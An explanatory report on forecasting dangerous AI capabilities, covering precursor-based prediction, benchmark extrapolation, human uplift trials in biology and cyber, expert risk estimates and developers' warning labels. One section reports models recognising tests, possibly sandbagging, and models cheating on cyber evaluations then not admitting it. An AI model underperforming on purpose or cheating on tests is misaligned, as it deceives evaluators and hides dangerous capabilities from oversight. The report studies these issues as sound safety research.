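A fairer test needs a target that is purely an ability and a precursor known to be one of its components. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used such a pair in very small language models. The ability is induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text when its beginning appears again. Models acquire it abruptly during training. The precursor is a part of the network that reads the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. Induction depends on this part because a model can only continue "A" with "B" if it has recorded that "B" came straight after "A".

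Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random seed. The models acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training run. Models that acquired the precursor early also acquired induction early, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

The training loss ranked the models equally well, with the same correlation of 0.977. However, its median warning was only 50 steps, because the loss reached its alarm level just as the ability appeared. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee a useful warning, which matters when reading other studies of precursors because they mostly report correlations.

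Howe also gave each forecast a margin of error. Howe used half of the models to calculate an interval 300 steps wide, which should contain the point at which the ability appears 90% of the time. It did so for all 15 of the remaining models. Howe then fixed the rule before applying it to new models. It was right for all 10 wider models trained on text with less repetition, and for 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

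False alarms are harder to measure, because that requires models that never acquire the ability. Howe set up 33 training runs that blocked induction, either by removing all repetition from the text or by giving the model too few layers. At first, the precursor gave no false alarms in these runs. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction. In that language, the precursor appeared in all ten blocked runs, giving a false alarm each time. It was still necessary for induction but no longer predicted it.

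A combined alarm, which went off only if the precursor was present and the model had also begun to copy sequences a little, gave no false alarms in the 33 runs. But if the actual false-alarm rate were 9%, 33 runs would still pass without a false alarm about one time in twenty.

The fixed lead of 975 steps broke down when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, for example, more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. What stayed fairly constant over 80 runs was a ratio, with both times counted from the start of training:

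t_event ≈ 1.19 × t_precursor

The precursor typically appeared 84% of the way through the training that led to the ability, and always between 74% and 90%. In another blind test, multiplying the time at which the precursor appeared by 1.11 to 1.36 gave a range that included the ability's arrival for all five models. If the precursor appeared on day 50 of a training run, this rule would place the ability around day 60, and between day 56 and day 68. This is a short warning. To get the four months that safeguards took in the earlier example, a developer would need a precursor that appeared 21 months into the run.

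Nobody knows whether large models follow the same ratio, and Howe does not claim that they do. The experiments cover one harmless ability in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. The precursor did appear before the ability in public models from three families, with up to a billion parameters. But most of these models have only one training run, so they can't show whether the timing is predictable from run to run.

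The method would be very hard to use at a frontier developer. Most dangerous abilities have no known internal precursor, and finding one is a research project in itself. The developer also trains one large model at a time and has no blocked runs with which to measure false alarms. Changes in training methods could shorten the warning too. In a separate set of 466 runs on simpler networks, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning under familiar conditions, but its warning time collapsed when the training changed.

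In the 30 original models, copying improved gradually before the sudden jump, but the timing of the two was unrelated (a correlation of −0.03). This should worry developers, whose precursor tests mostly measure behaviour. Behaviour helped filter out false alarms in the second language, but in the first, only the internal component predicted when the ability would arrive.

### Predicting one score from another

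Without a known internal precursor, developers have to predict from test scores. This works quite well when the model already exists and resembles earlier ones. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used 100 short questions from ordinary benchmarks to predict scores on four agentic tests, in which a model works through a long task with tools. For each of 14 models, they fitted the prediction to the other 13 and tested it on the one left out. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, ranging from 2.1 on a set of software bugs to 5.8 on a set of research questions. The short questions cost about a hundredth as much as the full tests, so a developer could use them repeatedly during training.

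A broad measure tends to predict better than any one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models and used the score to predict METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. The score explained 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Some single benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known test of fixing software bugs, did worse than guessing the average.

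A high figure of this kind can still leave large errors in predicted task length. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, task length grows exponentially with the capability score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores about 0.55 points higher than GPT-4.5, which corresponds to tasks nearly eight times as long. An error of 0.1 points in the score changes the predicted length by about 45%.

Precursor tests predict dangerous capability largely because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. Using three factors instead of one only modestly improved predictions for benchmarks left out of the analysis. About half of the variation in the main factor was associated with the models' release dates. Newer models are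 better at most things, so almost any two tests will appear to predict each other across models released over a few years.

None of Zhu's benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, but the finding suggests a stricter standard for precursor tests. A test for a precursor to scheming or hacking should predict the danger better than a general index does. Otherwise, the specialised test just measures how new the model is. Apollo Research's precursor scores followed the general index so closely that they might not have met this standard.

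*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, comes closer to testing dangerous capability, since one of its four subjects is cybersecurity. It addresses the problem that good models all get full marks on old tests. The researchers selected the tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved, and looked only at how newer models solved them. An AI judge compared two models' records of the same task and decided which model seemed more capable. The researchers used these comparisons to predict the newer model's ability on harder tasks that the judge never saw.

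For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model equalled the average older one. In cybersecurity alone, the figures were 0.26 and 1.39. That baseline is easy to beat, because the average older model is a poor guide to a new one when models are improving fast. Still, the result is encouraging for precursor tests, because it means that easy tasks can help predict performance on harder ones even after every model passes them. Much of the useful information was in the model's written reasoning. In a separate comparison, hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the error in cybersecurity from 0.20 to 0.75. This puts outside evaluators at a disadvantage, because they often cannot see the reasoning of commercial models.

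The method failed badly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, the error was 0.24 for the ordinary models of that period but 6.20 for the reasoning models, and the judge underestimated all five of them. Hiding their reasoning cut the error only to 3.37, so the length of the reasoning does not fully explain the failure. A developer using such a method to assess dangerous capabilities could have received a reassuring result for the models that had improved the most. Song and colleagues expect the same weakness in their own method and advise refitting it as new kinds of model arrive.

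### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

The methods above need a model that is finished or at least in training. To plan further ahead, a developer has to extrapolate from earlier models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to do this on 38 past models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The others first predicted a measure of general ability, then used it to predict the score. For the best models of each period, the typical error ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. The best method predicted general ability from release date, then the score from general ability.

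An error of 8 points is large for an alert because it equals almost three months of growth at the rate used earlier to calculate alert thresholds, 3 points a month. The back-test also used question-and-answer benchmarks and covered short periods, some of only two months, so it provides little evidence of how well the method forecasts hacking or AI research ability a year or two ahead.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would solve 90% of Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected organisations in April 2026, essentially saturated the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The central forecast was about eight months too late, and the outcome fell at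 the early edge of the interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before the shift to reasoning.

Forecasts based on trends in cyber scores also underestimated the pace of progress. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, an approach similar to METR's for software tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than either trend predicted. A safety buffer of three doublings would last two years at the first rate but 14 months at the second.

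These estimates are also uncertain because the test has too few hard tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI writes that it can't yet tell whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It adds that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, which an early-warning label is meant to indicate.

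Epoch AI measured the same jump with an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Results also depended on when the model was tested. An early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to outside organisations was much stronger. AISI also tested an earlier version first. When it tested a newer one, the model completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 out of 10 attempts. A developer who tests only once, partway through development, could easily miss a gain of this size.

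| Study | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Agentic scores of an existing model, from 100 short questions | 3.8 points on average |
| *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* | Ability of an existing model on harder tasks, from its work on easy ones | 0.26 (squared), but 6.20 for the first reasoning models in mathematics |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Scores of later models, from release date or training compute | 8 to 20 points, depending on the method |
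| Epoch AI | Cyber ability of new models, from the trend since early 2025 | About 7 months late for Mythos Preview and 3 for GPT-5.5 |

The errors are in different units, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. But most of the large errors were underestimates that occurred when a new kind of model arrived or progress sped up. Developers most need a warning at those times, and a margin for error based on the average past mistake will be too small.

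Some of the error may come from the records themselves. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the data. Benchmark scales had changed between versions, evaluators had changed their procedures, and many of the repeated measurements came from a few sources. An apparent acceleration could therefore be partly due to changes in testing. This is less likely to explain the cyber results, because AISI kept its procedure fixed to allow comparison and Epoch AI found a similar jump with a broader set of tests.

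### Models that recognise the test

All of these methods assume that a model does as well as it can. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and this ability grows with model size, according to research reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A model that recognises a test might deliberately score below its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging, and a dangerous capability could then be missed. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) treats sandbagging as a threat to capability tests in general, because a low score would no longer be good evidence that the ability is absent. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, and that a model could lower its score on dangerous-capability tests, on instruction or by its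 own choice, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It is unclear how much sandbagging distorts scores in practice. As of late 2025, AISI had seen models underperform when prompted to, but not spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). One study reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument* found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. But the review also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Models can also score too high by cheating, which could cause a false alarm. AISI caught all five leading models it examined cheating on cyber tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations,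 then fail to admit it* (2026).

### Scores as the target

These experiments predict only a model's result on another test. Cybench consists of contest puzzles. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. Even a perfect forecast of these results would not show whether a model could break into a company that was watching for intruders.

The experiments also test models working alone, so they can't measure uplift, the added ability a model gives a person, which many misuse thresholds describe. A model might answer every question about a laboratory procedure correctly and still be little help to a novice who can't carry it out. Another might fail to finish a task alone but give a skilled person the one step they lacked. Researchers have to give the model to people and see what they can do with it to distinguish these cases.

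## Whether high test scores mean real-world danger

Trials with people matter most in biology, where written tests no longer reassure developers much. A member of the team behind the largest laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026) that companies could once help rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than biologists. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. Developers then needed to know whether a novice with such a model could do laboratory work that the novice couldn't do without it.

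### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, such as science students with no laboratory experience, and assign them at random to two groups. The control group may use the internet but no AI, while the other group may use both. Ideally, graders judge everyone's work on a harmless stand-in task against criteria set in advance, without knowing which participants had access to AI. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled, and would have done better anyway.

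Researchers can report uplift as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but the first adds 4 successes per hundred people and the second adds 60.

A trial also needs enough participants to have high statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose each group has 75 people. If AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, the groups should have about 15 and 30 successes, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. If AI raises it from 5% to 10%, they should have about 4 and 8, a gap that would arise by chance quite often. AI doubles the success rate in both cases, but the trial will usually miss the second effect. If a trial has low power, the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

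### What written tests leave out

Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below expert level on multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023, but have since clearly passed expert level and approached full marks on most of these tests. Scores are still rising on some harder tests. In mid-2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, reported record scores for OpenAI's latest model in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

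People also do much better on such tests with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared biology novices with and without AI on written and computer-based tasks. Ten of the novices had no scientific background, and 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. But they did worse than the models alone, so they didn't make full use of the models' abilities.

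Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which no multiple-choice question measures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defines this as skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising subtle visual cues, and know-how that nobody writes down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) adds that experts write the test questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask a model, or may not notice when its answer is wrong.

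How much a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back is disputed. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and basic procedures. It found no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had thought. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a Los Alamos National Laboratory trial of ChatGPT that was about the same size and also found no statistically significant effect. Trials this small could easily miss even a large effect.

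### The 2025 laboratory trial

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It was run by Panoplia Laboratories, a research nonprofit since renamed Active Site, and partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models under test. However, Hong and colleagues publicly registered the main outcome before the participants began, and they state that the funders had no authority over the design.

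The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions for reaching them, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was success in all three "core" tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a low-risk virus.

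Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed all three core tasks. The success rates for single tasks come from the team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
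| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group's success rate on the main outcome was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual control rate of 6.6%, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, about one time in four.

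There were signs of a smaller benefit. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them more people succeeded in the group with AI than in the group without it. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, AI users did significantly better at cell culture (80% against 63%). The cell culture result is weaker evidence than the main result because it is one of several comparisons and leaves out those who dropped out.

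The participants' behaviour helps explain why such capable models helped so little. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though models can interpret photographs. Models often gave wrong answers about molecular cloning, the task on which the AI group did slightly worse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think less of AI's help, while the group without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

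The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on the average novice in mid-2025, but it may not show what a determined attacker could do. Participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions, and a real attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks. One unusually able person may also be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a group average is weak evidence of what such a person could do. In other respects the trial was easier than an attack would be, because the laboratory was fully equipped and participants never had to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

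### Trials of attack planning

Planning trials are quicker and need no laboratory. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, reviewed seven developers in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Anthropic reported that trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the capabilities and safety document released with the model.

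Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The average score with Opus 4 was 2.53 times the internet-only average, but every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

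Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but so close to it that Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had crossed its capability threshold. This caution was reasonable because the result was imprecise. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points on both averages. If both were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times.

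The upper line was also flawed, because no model could have reached an uplift of 5 times, however dangerous it was. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have produced an uplift of only 4 times. A ratio is therefore a poor warning measure when the control group already does fairly well.

The 2025 laboratory trial included Opus 4, so it offers a partial check on this warning. The upper end of its interval for uplift was 2.62, just below Anthropic's lower line. But Anthropic based its lines on an analysis of the risk of a whole attack, and the trial covered only part of one. If a model doubled the chance of success at each of two independent stages, it would quadruple the chance of completing both. The trial therefore makes the warning look less urgent but doesn't show that it was wrong.

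AISI has reported more uplift. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI tested feasibility in a real laboratory, which is a better check than a grader's opinion. It also reported from internal studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but that alone doesn't show how many would have succeeded without AI, the comparison that made the 2025 trial's result so surprising.

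### Newer models and more skilled people

Anthropic has since tested people with doctorates in biology, who would need less help to cause harm. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a trial in which such people were asked to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better procedures than a control group of six people who had only the internet.

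Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable, and even the best Mythos-assisted procedure had two. A perfect procedure would still have to be carried out, which Anthropic describes as difficult even for experts. The comparison between models is also rough, because people with the older Opus 4.5 had four days to spread the work over instead of three. They averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people with its successor.

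Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, gave non-experts significant uplift in chemistry compared with a control group that had only the internet. In biology, five three-person teams drafted catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

In a harmless exercise, six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outperformed all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But the exercise had no control group to confirm this estimate, and with only six teams, the ranking is uncertain.

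Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five biologists for Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card came out in September. This time the specialists narrowly won, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The results suggest that AI can replace much of the specialist knowledge needed for planning if its users already know biology and have expert help with the model, but they don't show that a student could do the laboratory work.

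### A trial of hacking

In cybersecurity, a model's advice is easier to act on because the model can supply code that someone can run immediately. AISI commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to test how much models help less skilled attackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 people into nearly equal groups with and without AI. The participants attempted three simulated multi-step attacks.

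Most differences in whole-attack completion rates between people with and without AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices basic skills and the motivation to continue, which could matter if it leads more people to attempt attacks.

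The models in the trial still had their safeguards. They refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore partly measured how well the safeguards worked, and it probably understates the uplift from models without safeguards, which is the uplift that matters for a label.

### How long a trial result lasts

A trial that finds little uplift becomes outdated sooner than one that finds a lot, because a model's successor will probably help people at least as much and might help them substantially more.

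| Trial | Newest models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, attack planning | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2.53 times the control score, but critical failures in every plan |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025), for the last weeks only | No significant uplift in the core tasks |
| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Mostly no significant uplift |
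| Anthropic, virus procedures | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Significantly better than the control group, but no complete procedure |

The hacking result is especially hard to apply to newer models. Participants finished in January 2026, and by the time the study appeared in May, Mythos Preview had solved all of AISI's longest hacking tasks. The laboratory result may hold somewhat longer, because better models don't directly improve novices' manual skills. But better answers on molecular cloning could remove one of the main obstacles participants faced.

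METR notes that developers launched four frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Since most of that cost is fixed, METR's author proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests given to each new model. This would work only if the developer could still strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it.

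### Expert estimates of the risk

A trial measures success at a task, so someone still has to estimate how that success would affect the risk of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to do this (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or through an attack.

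The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that some other AI capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

The median expert's estimate dropped to about 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and companies that make DNA had to screen their orders. These safeguards would remove more than 90% of the added risk, which is a large effect to assume for measures that no one has tested against a real attacker.

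Most of the panel expected AI to reach the virology milestone only after 2030, but o3 had reached it by April 2025, at least five years earlier than they predicted. Their mistake about timing does not show that their 1.5% estimate of the consequences was wrong, but it does mean that their warning already applied to existing models when it was published.

Nobody can check the risk estimates soon, because it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1.

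### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The laboratory trial was a rare chance to compare expert judgement with an outcome. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result beforehand: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

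| Success in all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, despite knowing the work best. The samples are too small to show that their field makes people worse forecasters, but the result is a reason not to rely on subject experts alone. Together with the missed virology milestone, it also suggests that experts can err in both directions. They underestimated how quickly models would improve on a written test and overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory.

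After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median dropped from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters thought that fivefold uplift in a trial would only roughly double the risk, evidently because they saw obstacles to an attack besides laboratory skill.

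The first survey of this panel also raises doubt about the earlier study's 1.5% estimate. By then, AI had passed the virology milestone, but the new panel's median was still 0.3%, even though its question covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage as well as those causing 100,000 deaths. The panels were different, and the second may have assumed that safeguards were working. People may also overestimate how much a capability will worry them when asked to imagine it. The new panel's members disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

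### Calculating risk from a score

A more explicit method is to divide an attack into stages and estimate each one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, does this with six parameters, drawing on past cases, comparisons with other fields and expert opinion. In its scenario, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also gives significant results in a study of attack planning. GovAI estimates that the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which it equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

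A trial can measure only one input to this model, the effect of AI. A standard calculation from the counts in the 2025 laboratory trial puts that effect between a loss of about 10 percentage points and a gain of about 7. Mid-2025 models therefore probably had a smaller effect than GovAI's scenario assumes, at least for people like the participants and over eight weeks. The trial's virus was also easier to make than influenza. The model's result also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed outside the laboratory.

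SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built similar models for cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue for converting capability scores into estimates of risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of attack. Experts look at an AI model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and estimate how such an AI model would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. AI systems simulating experts supply further estimates. A computer then draws many values from the estimated ranges and combines them into a range for total harm.

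Suppose 200 groups each attack five times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a model attracts 40 more groups, lets every group attack six times a year, and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to about $43 million, although no factor has grown by more than half. Errors also multiply, so if the experts' estimates of all four factors were double the true values, the estimated damage would be 16 times the true figure.

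This method lets people who disagree see which number they disagree about. Its weakness as an early warning is that it depends on a benchmark score. Mythos Preview has essentially saturated Cybench, so a formula based on that score would assign the same risk to every later model that also gets full marks. Security experts could instead estimate the final risk directly, using everything they know about a new model. Their estimates could take more evidence into account, but others would find it harder to spot mistakes in them.

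Forecasts for a short period are easier to check. For GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small group of experts estimated the chance that at least one attack by a worm (malicious software that spreads by itself) would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available. The outcome will be known soon, but it can test the higher estimate only if the capability becomes widely available, and one year is not enough to judge a forecast of such a rare event.

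## What became of the warnings developers issued

Developers have published several early-warning labels since 2025. For most of these labels, the developer reassesses the threshold within months, so some outcomes are already known.

The table below lists public labels from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between May 2025 and October 2026, with one row for each model and area of danger. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A label converts if its developer firmly states within twelve months that a model has reached the threshold. For a forecast, any later model from the same developer counts. A label is a false alarm if the developer judges its models to be below the threshold throughout that period. It stays unresolved if the developer makes no such judgement.

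Twelve months is a generous period for Google's alerts. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). An alert about a Critical Capability Level (CCL) therefore covered only the next few months.

| Published | Model | Area | Kind of label | Later determination | Interval | Who decided |
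|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN | Cannot rule out | None | Open after 18 months | Nobody yet |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Alert | Later models below the CCL | 12 months | Google |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's coming models | Biology | Approaching High | High as a precaution only | Open after 15 months | OpenAI, provisionally |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Alert, and cannot rule out | CCL not met | About 3 months | Google |
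| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber | Alert, repeated | Later models below the CCL | 12 months | Google |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber | Alert, repeated | Depends on Gemini 4 Argon | Open | Nobody yet |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's coming models | Cyber | Approaching High | High | 2 to 8 months | OpenAI |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber | Alert, repeated | Depends on Gemini 4 Argon | Open | Nobody yet |
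| August 2026 | Astra | Cyber | Cannot rule out Critical | Critical | 25 days | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber | Cannot rule out | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Biology | Cannot rule out | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Stealth | Cannot rule out | None | Open | Nobody yet |

In every settled case, the company that issued the label also decided whether it had come true.

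In February 2026, Anthropic said it was finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold for automated AI research. The table leaves out this remark because Anthropic did judge the model to be below the threshold. It also leaves out Google's smaller models, several of which appear in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its safety documents.

Ratings by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, are missing because they describe models' present abilities and don't forecast future ones. The laboratory sorts many developers' models into green, yellow and red zones. It placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and a few reasoning models there for self-replication, deception and scheming. It placed none there for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of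 the models were in the yellow zone. Counting these ratings model by model would also turn one institute's doubt about biology into a long list of unresolved labels that would dominate the record.

### Google's cyber alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Google model to set off the cyber alert. Google judged that the model had not reached the CCL itself, according to the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of AI systems.

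The alert is hard to date. Google updated its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 9 May, and in it promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 models became generally available. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came in June. British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. Outsiders can act on a label only once they can read it, so a late report shortens the lead time for everyone except the developer.

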